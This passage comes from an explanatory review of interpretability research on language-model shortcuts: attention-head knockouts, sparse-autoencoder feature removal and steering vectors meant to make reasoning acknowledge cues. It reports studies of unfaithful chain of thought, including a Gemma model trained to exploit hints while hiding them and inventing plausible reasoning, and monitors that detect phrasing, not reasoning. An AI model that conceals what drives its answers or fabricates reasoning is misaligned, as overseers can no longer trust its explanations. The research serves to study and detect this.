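Head 11 accounted for almost all of the effect, as switching it off alone gave a recovery of 1.848. If the heads' effects add up, head 11 lowers confidence by nearly twice the observed drop, and the rest of the model partly offsets this. That would fit Heimersheim and Nanda's warning about opposing heads. Switching the head off may also have created unfamiliar activations, as Huang warns, and the reversal may be partly a reaction to those.

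The study includes several comparisons on the same 20 families.

| Intervention | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Switch off the four heads in layer 16 | 1.870 |
| Switch off head 11 alone | 1.848 |
| Copy in activations from a stable family that also has an irrelevant detail | 0.590 |
| Copy in activations from a family with the same answer | 0.405 |
| Make the same knockout in layer 10 | 0.374 |
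| Switch off head 26 alone | 0.223 |
| Patch the whole residual stream at the last prompt token | 0.108 |
| Switch off several heads in layer 4 | 0.097 |
| Patch the whole residual stream at the irrelevant detail | 0.032 |
| Add random perturbations of the same size in layer 16 | 0.021 |
| Copy in activations from an unrelated family | −0.037 |

In every family, the head knockout had a larger effect than nearly all of the 20 random perturbations tried, which is good evidence that its effect doesn't come from a general disturbance to the model. The layer 10 result is less reassuring, because switching off heads in a different place still removed more than a third of the drop. A stricter control would follow Huang and compare the chosen heads with many random sets of heads from the same layer.

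Copying activations from a stable family removed 59% of the drop, compared with 184.8% for switching off head 11. Mishra and colleagues attribute the difference, 68% of head 11's effect, specifically to sensitivity. That interpretation is uncertain because the copied activations come from a real prompt and may disturb the model less than switching a head off, which could explain part of the difference. Another planned control, using families with renamed variables, produced no usable results because of a defect in how the researchers selected the families.

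To check for damage, they measured accuracy on 40 other families. It rose from 0.700 to 0.713, within the 5% tolerance they had set in advance. This test is small and covers only the same kind of physics question, so it provides no evidence about the model's other abilities.

The four heads also mattered in ten families that the researchers had not used to select them. Recovery averaged 2.177 but varied by question type. It was above 0.5 in all five families with an irrelevant quantity in different units from the answer, but below 0.35 in four of the five unit-conversion families. This supports the view that unit conversions involve a different problem.

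Mishra and colleagues then tried to make 30 stable families sensitive by adding the probe's direction to the activations. At twice the probe's normal scale, 37% of the families crossed the threshold. Copying activations from sensitive families into stable ones worked better, raising S by at least 0.3 nats in 86 of 100 pairs. The probe's direction therefore seems to capture only part of what makes the model sensitive.

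#### Llama and DeepSeek

The head knockout did not work reliably in the other two models. In Llama, switching off several heads in layer 21 gave an average recovery of 1.748, similar to the result for Qwen, but the 95% interval runs from −3.461 to 6.653, so the intervention could have had no effect or made the problem much worse. Switching off a single head in layer 18 gave 0.358, which the researchers describe as weak. In DeepSeek, a knockout in layer 44 gave 0.086.

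Part of the difficulty is that recovery is measured relative to the original drop, so a small drop can inflate it. If the drop is only 0.1 nats, a change of 0.3 gives a recovery of 3, although the model's confidence has barely moved. A few families with small drops can dominate the average, and Llama was less sensitive than Qwen to begin with. Later searches found a head in Llama's layer 21 with a recovery of 1.847, but Mishra and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because the records of those runs are incomplete. A fair test of Llama and DeepSeek would need families in which each model shows a large drop.

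## Finding and removing shortcut features with sparse autoencoders

Switching off an attention head removes everything the head does, including functions unrelated to the shortcut. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give researchers smaller units to remove. Unlike a probe, an SAE needs no labelled examples of the shortcut, so it may reveal one that nobody suspected.

### Training an SAE

An SAE is a small network in two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature activations f, and the decoder uses them to build an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

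f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. Column i of W_dec is the direction dᵢ that feature i contributes. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, train their SAE to minimise:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises errors in the approximation. The second penalises active features, which pushes most activations to zero. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could shrink the penalty without changing the approximation, for example by halving every activation and doubling every direction.

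In the earlier two-dimensional example, suppose the dictionary contains u = (1, 0), v = (0.6, 0.8) and a third direction, (0, 1). The vector h = (4, 2) equals 4u plus twice the third direction, with activations that add up to 6. It also equals 2.5u + 2.5v, with activations that add up to 5, so the second version has the lower penalty. With λ = 0.4, this exact reconstruction has a loss of 0.4 × 5 = 2.00. Lowering both activations to 2.375 reduces the penalty to 1.90 but adds an error of 0.05, for a total loss of 1.95, so training slightly understates both features.

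To remove feature v, a researcher subtracts its contribution from h. If we ignore the understatement, this gives (4, 2) − 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.5, 0), whereas projecting out the whole direction v gave (1.6, −1.2). Removing the feature preserves more of the useful reading along u, which falls from 4 to 2.5 instead of 1.6. But it leaves a reading of 1.5 along v, so a probe may still detect a property after researchers have set its feature to zero.

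Researchers normally leave the error x − x̂ in place when they remove a feature, because otherwise the model would also lose everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. The error can be substantial. Galichin and colleagues trained an SAE with 65,536 features on a billion tokens, using activation vectors with 4,096 entries. On average, 85 features were active at a time, and they explained 84.2% of the variance in the activations. If a shortcut operates through the remaining 15.8%, removing features won't affect it.

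An SAE can also miss a shortcut for other reasons. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that in standard SAEs with around 4,000 features, about 20% never activate. SAEs trained from different random seeds also often learn different sets of features. Failing to find a shortcut feature in one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model has no shortcut.

### Labelling and ranking features

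Training produces numbered features without names. To label one, researchers read the passages where it is most active and check which words become more or less likely when they remove it. If a feature is most active on "she" and "her" and makes other words about women more likely, they might call it a female-gender feature. The label is a hypothesis based on a sample of text, and the feature may respond to something else in other texts.

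Nobody can read tens of thousands of features this way, so researchers first rank them by their effect on some measure m of the output. The *indirect effect* of setting feature i to zero is:

IEᵢ = m(with fᵢ = 0) − m(original)

Calculating this exactly takes a separate run of the model for each feature. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, estimate all the effects from gradients instead:

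IEᵢ ≈ −fᵢ × ∂m/∂fᵢ

If a feature has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.3, removing it should lower m by about 1.2. The estimate assumes the effect is proportional to the activation. It was accurate for most features but too small in the earliest layers, so Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients, computed at ten points between zero and the actual activation.

Many other studies rank features by how closely their activations track a behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared this approach with a gradient-based one on four pairs of models and SAEs. When removing a single feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output measure would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, while a linear probe did so in only 17% to 35%. The probe's misses presumably include cases where it predicted no change,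 because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change when the feature is active only on earlier tokens.

In an example chosen afterwards as an illustration, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature ranked first by an association measure hardly changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been lowering the probability of the answer. Tiwari and colleagues found a similar gap between a feature's alignment with a probe and its effect on the output.

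### SHIFT

A ranking shows which features affect the output, but someone still has to decide which of them shouldn't. In Marks and colleagues' method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), a human reviewer makes this decision.

A classifier was trained to tell professors from nurses in short biographies, using the activations of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get every example right from gender alone, and no training label would correct it.

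The researchers ranked features by their effect on the classifier and selected 67. They interpreted each one by reading general text where it was active, without using any more labelled biographies, and judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession. Some of these promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. The researchers set all 55 to zero and tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

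| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Right on biographies that fit the training pattern | Right on biographies that break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the first two because half of the test biographies fit the training pattern, and on the other half every answer matches either the person's profession or their gender, but not both.

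The original classifier was right about only a quarter of the male nurses and female professors, and SHIFT raised this to 84.5%. Accuracy on the other biographies fell by about seven points from 99.3%, but the classifier trained on balanced data does no better on them (92.4%). The original's higher accuracy evidently depended on the shortcut, so successfully removing it should lower accuracy somewhat on data where the shortcut works.

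Retraining used the same biased biographies, but with the 55 features still switched off, the classifier had little gender information to relearn from. (Concept ablation fine-tuning, a related method, removes unwanted directions while the language model itself is training.)

The reviewers' judgements worked as well as balanced labels, which SHIFT does not use. Picking 55 features with the help of those labels also gave 88.5%, but picking 55 individual neurons with them gave only 75.5%. A human could not have chosen among the neurons, since essentially none were interpretable.

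#### Ten features that respond to words

Ten of the 55 features come from the SAE at the embedding layer, where the model has not yet combined words with their context, so these features can respond only to particular tokens. Removing just these ten raises accuracy to 85.6%, which achieves about 89% of the improvement from removing all 55. Accuracy on the worst of the four groups is 72.3%, compared with 76.0% when all 55 are removed.

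Removing only the other 45 features gives 84%, with 58.5% on the worst group. Removing either set alone therefore achieves most of the gain, which suggests that the two sets carry much of the same information.

Removing the shortcut doesn't require an SAE. Deleting pronouns and titles such as "she" and "Mr" from the biased biographies, then training a classifier on the activations of Pythia's layer 1, gives 93.7%, about as good as SHIFT with retraining. The same deletion gives only 86.5% at layer 4, where the original classifier reads its input. With a different language model, a classifier that reads only the average word embedding reaches 92.7%.

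The experiment therefore does not show whether SHIFT can remove a shortcut that a model works out from context. Following an expert's suggestion is probably such a shortcut, since the model has to connect the suggestion to one of the answers. Deleting the word "professor" would not stop it from following a suggestion that is worded differently.

SHIFT may have an advantage over deleting words, because a reviewer could discover from the features that a classifier relies on gender, while someone who deletes words has to know this already. But Marks and colleagues built gender into the training set, and most people would have suspected it, so their experiment is a weak test of discovery.

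### The removal test in SAEBench

*SAEBench*, a collection of tests for comparing SAEs, includes a version of SHIFT called *spurious correlation removal*. The test trains a classifier on data where an unwanted attribute is correlated with the target, zeroes the SAE features that encode the attribute, and measures accuracy on balanced data. An SAE does well if it represents the attribute and the target with separate features. If one feature responds to both nurses and women, removing it also makes the classifier worse at identifying profession.

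Such results can be compared by how far removal closes the gap between the original classifier and one trained on balanced data. For the biographies, SHIFT closes (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86 of the gap before retraining, and removing the ten word features closes 0.76.

Brzozowski and Chung published some of the latest results on this test in May 2026. Each SAE feature has two directions, one the encoder uses to detect it and one the decoder uses to write it back. Standard training lets these differ, and for many features their dot product is close to zero. Brzozowski and Chung suspect that such features are artefacts of training, and build the SAE so that the dot product is always 1.

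They compared this *aligned training* with standard training on two language models, using SAEs with about 65,000 features. On Pythia 160M, aligned SAEs scored higher at every level of sparsity. On Gemma 2 2B, standard SAEs scored slightly higher with up to about 110 features active at a time. Beyond that, aligned SAEs scored higher, by a growing margin.

Brzozowski and Chung take the Gemma result to mean that alignment helps more when an SAE has to be more selective. This seems backwards, because an SAE with more features active at a time is less selective. In their Gemma results, alignment helps least when each activation uses the fewest features, which is also when a person would have the fewest to inspect.

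The experiment compares two ways of training an SAE, so it doesn't show that either one removes a shortcut better than a method without an SAE. The objection to the original experiment may also apply here. If the unwanted attribute is as closely tied to individual words as gender is to pronouns, an SAE could score highly by isolating those words.

### Features for reasoning

The classifier's shortcut affected a label. For explanatory shortcuts, a more useful feature would be active when a model is really reasoning and inactive when it only writes in the style of reasoning. Galichin and colleagues looked for reasoning features in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

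They began with words. They compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on a set of problems with ordinary written solutions to the same problems, and chose ten words that were much more frequent in the reasoning and seemed to express doubt, reflection or exploration. Words of this kind include "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively". They then scored each feature i by how much it favours text around those words:

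ReasonScoreᵢ = aᵢHᵢ^α − bᵢ

Here aᵢ is the feature's share of all feature activation near the ten words, from two tokens before each word to three tokens after it, and bᵢ is its share everywhere else. Hᵢ measures how evenly the feature responds to the ten words, from 0 if it responds to only one to 1 if it responds equally to all. A feature that responds equally to two words and not to the other eight has an H of 0.30. Because α is set to 0.7, this multiplies the feature's share by about 0.43.

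The researchers manually reviewed the 200 highest-scoring features. They judged that 46 reliably matched uncertainty, exploration or reflection, and could not confidently interpret the others.

#### Amplifying the features

To see what the features do, the researchers amplified them one at a time as the model wrote. At layer 19, they added the feature's direction, scaled by twice its maximum activation, to the model's activations. They tested the model on AIME, GPQA Diamond and MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Some of their results follow, based on the majority answer from four attempts at each question.

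| Amplified feature | AIME | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Reasoning length on MATH-500 (thousands of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 3.9 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 4.1 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 4.7 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 3.6 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 3.4 |

The 2.2% performance gain and 20.5% longer reasoning reported in the paper's abstract come from different features. Feature 4395 raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 2.2 percentage points and made reasoning about 5% longer. Feature 16778 made reasoning 20.5% longer but raised accuracy by only 0.8 points. The largest gain on AIME came from feature 61104, which shortened reasoning on all three benchmarks. Longer reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain all of the gains.

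The gains are also uncertain. AIME has 30 questions, so the rise from 53.3% to 66.7% is only four more correct answers. The 2.2-point gain on MATH-500 is 11 more correct answers. The researchers first tested all 46 features on MATH-500 and kept the nine that helped most, so chance probably contributed to those features' later scores on the same problems. Of the other 37 features, 29 made little difference and eight lowered accuracy by up to 4 points.

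Six of the seven features in the published results raised accuracy on all three benchmarks, which is somewhat reassuring. However, all the features were compared with the same unsteered run, and if that run scored slightly low by chance, every feature would look helpful. Amplifying random features by the same amount would be a better comparison.

Galichin and colleagues also asked whether reasoning training had created these features. They trained an SAE on the original Llama model, then continued training the SAE with the reasoning model, with text from DeepSeek-R1, or with both. None of the 46 features had a close match when only the model changed, and 4% had one when only the text changed. When both changed, 51% or 60% had one, depending on which changed first.

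This is decent evidence that the features depend on something the model learned in reasoning training, and do not simply come from reading text that often contains "wait". But reasoning training also taught the model to write "wait" often, so a feature that prepares it to write the word would appear at the same stage as a feature for reconsidering an answer.

### Reasoning or the words that go with it

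Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tried to separate the two possibilities. They used six open-weight models with up to 12 billion parameters. One was the same distilled model, for which they used the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained.

For each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they chose the 100 features whose activations differed most between reasoning and general web text, as measured by Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread within each group. They then found the words that activated each feature most and inserted some into web text that contained no reasoning. One version of the test inserted three of these words, and others inserted short phrases or a word with its usual context.

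Inserting the words made between 45% and 90% of the features more active. These include some weak effects because the researchers counted any statistically significant increase with a Cohen's d of at least 0.2. If activations followed a bell curve, a d of 0.2 would mean that a text with the added words activated the feature more than one without them only about 56% of the time. The researchers also classified each feature by its strongest result across several kinds of insertion, which gave it several chances to qualify.

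A stricter count includes only features with a d of at least 0.8, for which the figure would be about 71%. In the main experiments, between 23 and 66 of the 100 features passed this threshold. For the SAE from Galichin and colleagues, 46 features passed on a set of maths problems and 25 on general questions, compared with 77 and 59 on the looser count. Individual words therefore explain a large share of the candidates, but not necessarily most of them.

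#### Why an SAE might favour words

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this result. Suppose reasoning always adds a signal of size 1 along one direction, for a word such as "wait", and a second signal of about the same total size that varies with the content and is spread over 100 directions. The second signal is then typically about 0.1 along each of those directions.

Suppose also that the sparsity penalty lowers every activation by 0.3 and sets any activation below 0.3 to zero. The word signal falls to 0.7. The varying signal remains only along directions where it exceeds three times its typical size. It keeps less than 0.3% of its energy (the sum of its squared values), according to the formula that Ma and colleagues derive.

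The argument assumes that the SAE already has ideal directions and that the content of reasoning varies evenly across all of them. If reasoning had a few stable components, an SAE could keep those too. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their experiments, which seems appropriate.

#### Searching for counterexamples

The remaining features did not respond reliably to added words. For 248 of these, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro guess what each feature detected and write two kinds of text to test whether it detected reasoning. The first kind contained no reasoning but was meant to activate the feature to at least half of its highest level on the original examples. The second paraphrased those examples and was meant to keep the feature below a twentieth of that level. The search for such texts ran for up to ten rounds.

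None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or "I need to figure out", and others on formal phrases such as "The problem asks". A monitor based on these features would detect explanatory phrasing whether or not the model was reasoning.

The standard is strict because a capable model gets repeated attempts to make each feature fail. Features with uncontroversial labels might fail it too, and running the same search on some of them would show how much the failures mean. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features. Reasoning could involve many features together, or a feature could respond partly to a phrase and partly to the reasoning around it.

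#### Whether both results can stand

The two sets of results are compatible. Suppose a feature responds to "wait" and also makes the model more likely to write it. Amplifying the feature would make the model write "wait" more often, and the model would tend to check its work after writing it. The reasoning could become longer and the answers slightly better even though the feature represented only a word. Ma and colleagues describe this possibility themselves.

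Galichin and colleagues' finding that amplifying certain features changes how a model reasons therefore still holds, though the gains in accuracy are less certain than the changes in length. Their stronger claim, that these features are responsible for the model's reasoning mechanisms, needs more evidence. ReasonScore selects features by their activity near particular words, so many of them probably respond to words.

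Ma and colleagues did not refute the stronger claim either. They used the same SAE but chose candidates by Cohen's d instead of ReasonScore, so their candidates may include few of the 46 features.

Their steering experiment also used a different model. They amplified the top three features in Gemma 3 12B, and accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. They call the changes "minimal" in their abstract, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 24 points. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%. A score of 13.6% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer, perhaps because the intervention was too strong. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about what the features represent.

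A direct test would apply the word insertions and paraphrases to each of the 46 features. Researchers could also amplify a feature while preventing the model from writing the ten reasoning words. If the benefit disappeared, it probably came from those words.

### Applying old features to a changed model

Training an SAE takes a lot of compute, so developers might prefer to train one on the original model and keep using it after fine-tuning. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar tested whether an SAE reused this way could reveal a model that had learned to hide a shortcut.

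Researchers used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them. The trained model got 98% of questions right with a hint and 38% without one. It never mentioned the hint in its chain of thought and made up plausible reasoning instead. The researchers could then look for an explanatory shortcut they had deliberately trained into the model.

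They used transcoders, which are close relatives of SAEs. A transcoder takes the input to an MLP and reproduces the MLP's output from features, so it can replace the MLP in the computation. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses transcoders to graph the computation behind each step of a chain of thought. Singhal and Kumar used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can also contribute to several later layers.

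Other researchers had trained these transcoders on the original Gemma model. Singhal and Kumar applied them to the fine-tuned one and looked for places where the reconstruction got worse, assuming that fine-tuning had added new computation there. The changes were mostly in layers 20 to 23. They also found two features, in layers 12 and 15, that were active on every prompt they tested but never active in the original model. They think these may be part of the mechanism that hides the hint.

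However, fine-tuning also changed harmless things, such as the format of the replies. The hint-specific part of the change was about a tenth of the total, and the transcoders could not separate it from the rest. A feature that is active on every prompt might respond to the new format and be unrelated to hiding hints.

The same problem affects another of their conclusions. Reconstruction changes under correct and wrong hints had a correlation of 0.971, which Singhal and Kumar regard as proof that the model learned to conceal hints whatever their content. But suppose the general change is identical in both conditions and has ten times the standard deviation of the part specific to hints. The correlation would then be about 0.99 even if the hint-specific parts were uncorrelated.

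To isolate the hint-specific part of the rise in reconstruction error, the researchers could train a second copy of Gemma on the same questions and reply format but without hints, then compare the two copies' errors. Without that comparison, a rise shows only that fine-tuning changed the model.

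## Steering models to acknowledge the cues they use

Researchers remove attention heads and SAE features to stop a model from using a shortcut. They can also leave the shortcut in place and try to make the model acknowledge it, so that a model that follows a professor's suggestion at least mentions the professor. One way to try this is to steer the model while it writes its reasoning. Cox and colleagues also used steering, but to flip answers.

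### Building the vector

The usual method starts with prompts that all contain a cue. A researcher collects the model's replies and sorts them by whether the reasoning mentions the cue. For each reply, the researcher averages the activations at one layer over all the tokens the model wrote, then averages these vectors within each group and subtracts:

v = (average for replies that acknowledge the cue) − (average for replies that do not)

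Every prompt contains the cue, so v should not simply represent the cue's presence. A direction for "a professor has suggested an answer" might make the model follow the professor's suggestion more often. But the groups can still differ in other ways. Replies that mention the professor contain the word "professor", and more of them may come from questions that are hard for the model.

The researcher then scales v to length 1, multiplies it by a strength α and adds the result to the residual stream at every token the model generates.

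*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, 2026) compares this *contrastive* vector with three alternatives. A *synthetic* vector uses template text that mentions or ignores the cue, which avoids having to collect and label the model's own replies. The other two methods use gradient descent instead of averages, adjusting the vector until the steered model is likely to produce a chosen text. One version uses text that mentions the particular cue, and the *generic* version uses text in which the model resolves to consider the hints in the problem.

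### Choosing a layer and a strength

To choose a layer, Nguyen and colleagues trained a linear probe at each one to predict whether a reply would acknowledge the cue. They steered at the layer whose probe had the highest AUROC on the test replies. They admit this criterion is weak, because every probe overfitted its training data, which in some settings had only about 260 replies.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best layer's AUROC was only 0.61 to 0.70. With about 140 test replies, the best of 40 probes that guessed at random would reach about 0.61 if their errors were independent, so some of the chosen layers may be close to arbitrary. Choosing layers this way probably doesn't inflate the steering results much, because the researchers did not choose them by how well steering worked.

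A layer where a probe works well may not be a good layer for steering. When Nguyen and colleagues steered Gemma-3 12B on GPQA with four different cues, the cue with the highest AUROC had the smallest steering effect. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) likewise concludes that successful probing does not imply that steering will work. A more direct method would be to steer at several layers on a separate validation set and keep the layer with the largest gain.

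A small steering strength α may do nothing, while a large one can make the text incoherent. Nguyen and colleagues tried values of 2.5, 5 and 7.5, and their main results use 5.

### Recovery of up to 46%

Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots (2026) report the more optimistic result in *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models*. They studied models trained to reason at length and found directions for faithfulness in the middle-to-late layers. Steering along such directions achieved "monitorability recovery rates" of up to 46%, with collateral effects below 5%. Vectors built from synthetic text worked about as well as those built from the models' own replies.

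Nguyen and colleagues calculate the recovery rate only over replies that were unfaithful before steering. They count replies that become unfaithful under steering separately, as collateral effects. The 46% figure is the best result rather than a typical one.

Occhipinti and colleagues presented their work at *The 3rd Workshop on Test-Time Updates (TTU)* (2026), held at the machine-learning conference ICLR. According to its early call for papers (2025), the workshop would accept submissions of up to four pages and publish no proceedings, so the result has probably had less scrutiny than a full conference paper would.

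### Converted and regressed replies

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether steering works more widely, using Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B. The questions came from MMLU, GPQA and BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Each prompt suggested a wrong answer through one of four cues:

- a Stanford professor's opinion
- metadata that listed an answer with a success rate of 89%
- grading code that accepted only one option
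- a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer

They tested all four cues on GPQA but only the professor cue on MMLU and BBH. The models always generated the most likely next token, so the researchers could compare each steered reply with an unsteered reply to the same prompt.

A reply is *converted* if it acknowledges the cue only with steering, and *regressed* if it acknowledges the cue only without steering. The change in the acknowledgement rate is:

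Δ_ack = (converted − regressed) / all replies

For Gemma-3 12B with the professor's suggestion, about 46 of 160 MMLU replies converted and 5 regressed, a net rate of (46 − 5) / 160 ≈ 0.26. On GPQA, about 31 of 139 converted but 22 regressed, a net rate of (31 − 22) / 139 ≈ 0.06.

The GPQA result would look much better if reported as a recovery rate. Before steering, about 63 of the 139 replies did not mention the professor; with steering, 31 of those (49%) did. That is slightly above the best rate Occhipinti and colleagues report, but the overall acknowledgement rate rose by only about six percentage points.

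Converting their result to a value of Δ_ack requires knowing how often the models acknowledged cues before steering. Suppose steering adds a mention of the cue to 46% of the replies that omitted it and removes the mention from 5% of the replies that had one. If 10% of replies mentioned the cue before steering, the overall rate rises by 0.9 × 0.46 − 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.41. If 90% did, it rises by 0.1 × 0.46 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.001. The 46% is a share of the replies that omitted the cue before steering, while the 0.26 is a net change across all replies.

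### One model out of three

Steering had almost no effect on Gemma-3 4B. It hardly changed Qwen-3.5 9B's results on MMLU or BBH, and on GPQA it increased acknowledgement for some cues and reduced it for others. Only Gemma-3 12B acknowledged cues reliably more often, and the gain varied by benchmark and cue. With the professor's suggestion, the gain was 0.26 on MMLU (90% interval ±0.07), 0.10 on BBH (±0.05) and 0.06 on GPQA (±0.09). Across the four cues on GPQA, it ranged from 0.01 for the grading code to 0.18 for the unauthorised access.

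Gemma-3 12B was the largest of the three models, but three are too few to show that size was the reason. The steering layer also differed between datasets (layer 10 for MMLU, 3 for BBH and 15 for GPQA), so differences in results between datasets may partly reflect the choice of layer.

Where steering worked, a vector built with one cue worked about as well on another cue as a vector built for that cue, and vectors also transferred between datasets. A transferred vector's effect correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the vector built for the test dataset, but at only 0.22 with its own effect on the dataset it came from. The 0.97 is too high because both measurements share the same test replies, but the correlation was still 0.75 when the researchers used separate halves of the data. This transfer is evidence against the vector merely representing the word "professor".

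The results also suggest that many other vectors might have worked. All four construction methods gave gains of 0.24 to 0.28 on MMLU. Yet for the professor's suggestion on GPQA, the vectors built by gradient descent were almost at right angles to those built from averages. Strength also made little difference to the contrastive vector's gain on MMLU, which was 0.28 at a strength of 2.5, 0.26 at 5 and 0.28 at 7.5.

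Nguyen and colleagues do not report steering with random vectors of the same length, which would be the obvious check. On MMLU, the 46 conversions and 5 regressions show a clear shift towards mentioning the professor, whatever its cause. The 31 conversions and 22 regressions on GPQA look more like a general disturbance that changed many replies in both directions.

### Whether the models still followed the cue

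If steering made the cue more prominent, the model might follow it more often and therefore mention it more often. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also measured cue use, which they defined as choosing the suggested option. *Hidden cue use* is the share of replies choosing that option that do not acknowledge the cue. Each entry below gives the rate without steering, then with it.

| Model and questions | Cue use | Acknowledgement | Hidden cue use |
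|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B, GPQA, all four cues | 0.63 → 0.64 | 0.52 → 0.51 | 0.39 → 0.40 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B, GPQA, all four cues | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.47 → 0.48 | 0.46 → 0.41 |
| Gemma-3 12B, GPQA, all four cues | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.47 → 0.54 | 0.48 → 0.42 |
| Gemma-3 12B, GPQA, professor | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.55 → 0.62 | 0.39 → 0.37 |
| Gemma-3 12B, MMLU, professor | 0.32 → 0.35 | 0.62 → 0.89 | 0.31 → 0.05 |

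Cue use stayed roughly the same throughout, so more frequent use does not explain the higher acknowledgement rates. On MMLU, the model still chose the professor's wrong answer about a third of the time, but its reasoning now nearly always mentioned the professor when it did.

Combining the three MMLU rates gives an approximate breakdown of 100 replies.

| | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
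| Chooses the suggested answer and mentions the professor | 22 | 33 |
| Chooses the suggested answer without mentioning the professor | 10 | 2 |
| Chooses another answer and mentions the professor | 40 | 56 |
| Chooses another answer without mentioning the professor | 28 | 9 |

Steering added 27 mentions, and 16 of them were in replies that did not choose the suggested answer. By the same calculation, essentially all of the extra mentions on GPQA were in such replies. These mentions may be accurate, as when a model considers the professor's opinion and rejects it, but they don't reveal hidden shortcuts.

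Choosing the suggested option is also an imperfect measure of cue use. Without a cue, Gemma-3 12B gets only 34% of GPQA questions right. If its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would choose the suggested one about 22% of the time even without the suggestion. That could account for a third of its apparent use of the professor's suggestion on GPQA, and in those cases a reply that didn't mention the professor might be accurate. On MMLU, where the model gets 81% right without a cue, it would choose the suggested option only about 6% of the time under the same assumption.

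Nguyen and colleagues defend their measure by noting that the suggested option accounts for 76% to 87% of all errors, far more than an even spread would produce. This is good evidence that the cues have a large effect, but it doesn't show which replies they affected. The measure also misses cases where the cue influenced the reasoning but the model chose another option.

The acknowledgement rates depend on a single judge, GPT-5-nano, which the researchers did not check against human labels. The judge that Zaman and Srivastava used for a similar task made many mistakes. If GPT-5-nano makes the same mistakes on steered and unsteered replies, some of them will cancel out in the comparison. But steering may also change the style of the replies, which could change the mistakes the judge makes.

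### Accuracy and degenerate text

Nguyen and colleagues report the largest loss of accuracy, 0.07, for Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, the setting that also had the largest gain in acknowledgement. This is about 11 more wrong answers in 160. Cue use rose by only 0.03, so following the professor more often can't explain the whole loss. Accuracy changed by 0.01 or less on BBH and GPQA with the same cue, and the changes for other models and cues went in both directions. The researchers call the overall effect on accuracy small, which is fair as an average, but a developer would probably want to use steering where it increases acknowledgement most.

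Steering also produced more *degenerate* text, meaning replies that loop, repeat themselves severely or become incoherent. The rate rose by 0.02 to 0.03 on average and by 0.08 in the worst GPQA case, Qwen-3.5 9B with the grading code. Question selection could explain part of this rise. The researchers kept only questions whose unsteered reply was not degenerate, so the rate started near zero and could hardly fall. Even a harmless change to the activations might make some replies loop. Steering with random vectors would also show how much degenerate text an arbitrary disturbance produces.

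### What a mention reveals

Before steering, 22 of the 62 MMLU replies that mentioned the professor chose the suggested answer, or about 35%. With steering, 33 of 89 did, or 37%. These rates are barely higher than the 32% and 35% among all replies, so a mention of the professor alone would hardly help a reader predict whether the model followed the suggestion.

The judge had instructions to count any sign that the model was aware of the cue, although a reader could learn more from how the reasoning describes the professor's influence. As in the loan experiment, a reply that falsely denies using the cue therefore counts as acknowledging it, and here that lowers the hidden-use rate. Steering could also make a model mention a professor who had no effect on its answer. A higher acknowledgement rate therefore doesn't establish that the explanations are faithful. Zaman and Srivastava similarly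 argue that failing to mention a cue doesn't establish that an explanation is unfaithful.

A stronger test would check whether the parts of the computation associated with the reasoning actually affect the answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, attempted this with SAEs on five models of up to 9 billion parameters. They had each model answer a question directly and again after a chain of thought, and found the features that were active at the answer position both times. Then they removed these shared features from the direct run and measured the drop in the probability of the answer:

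Δp = p(answer) − p(answer with the shared features removed)

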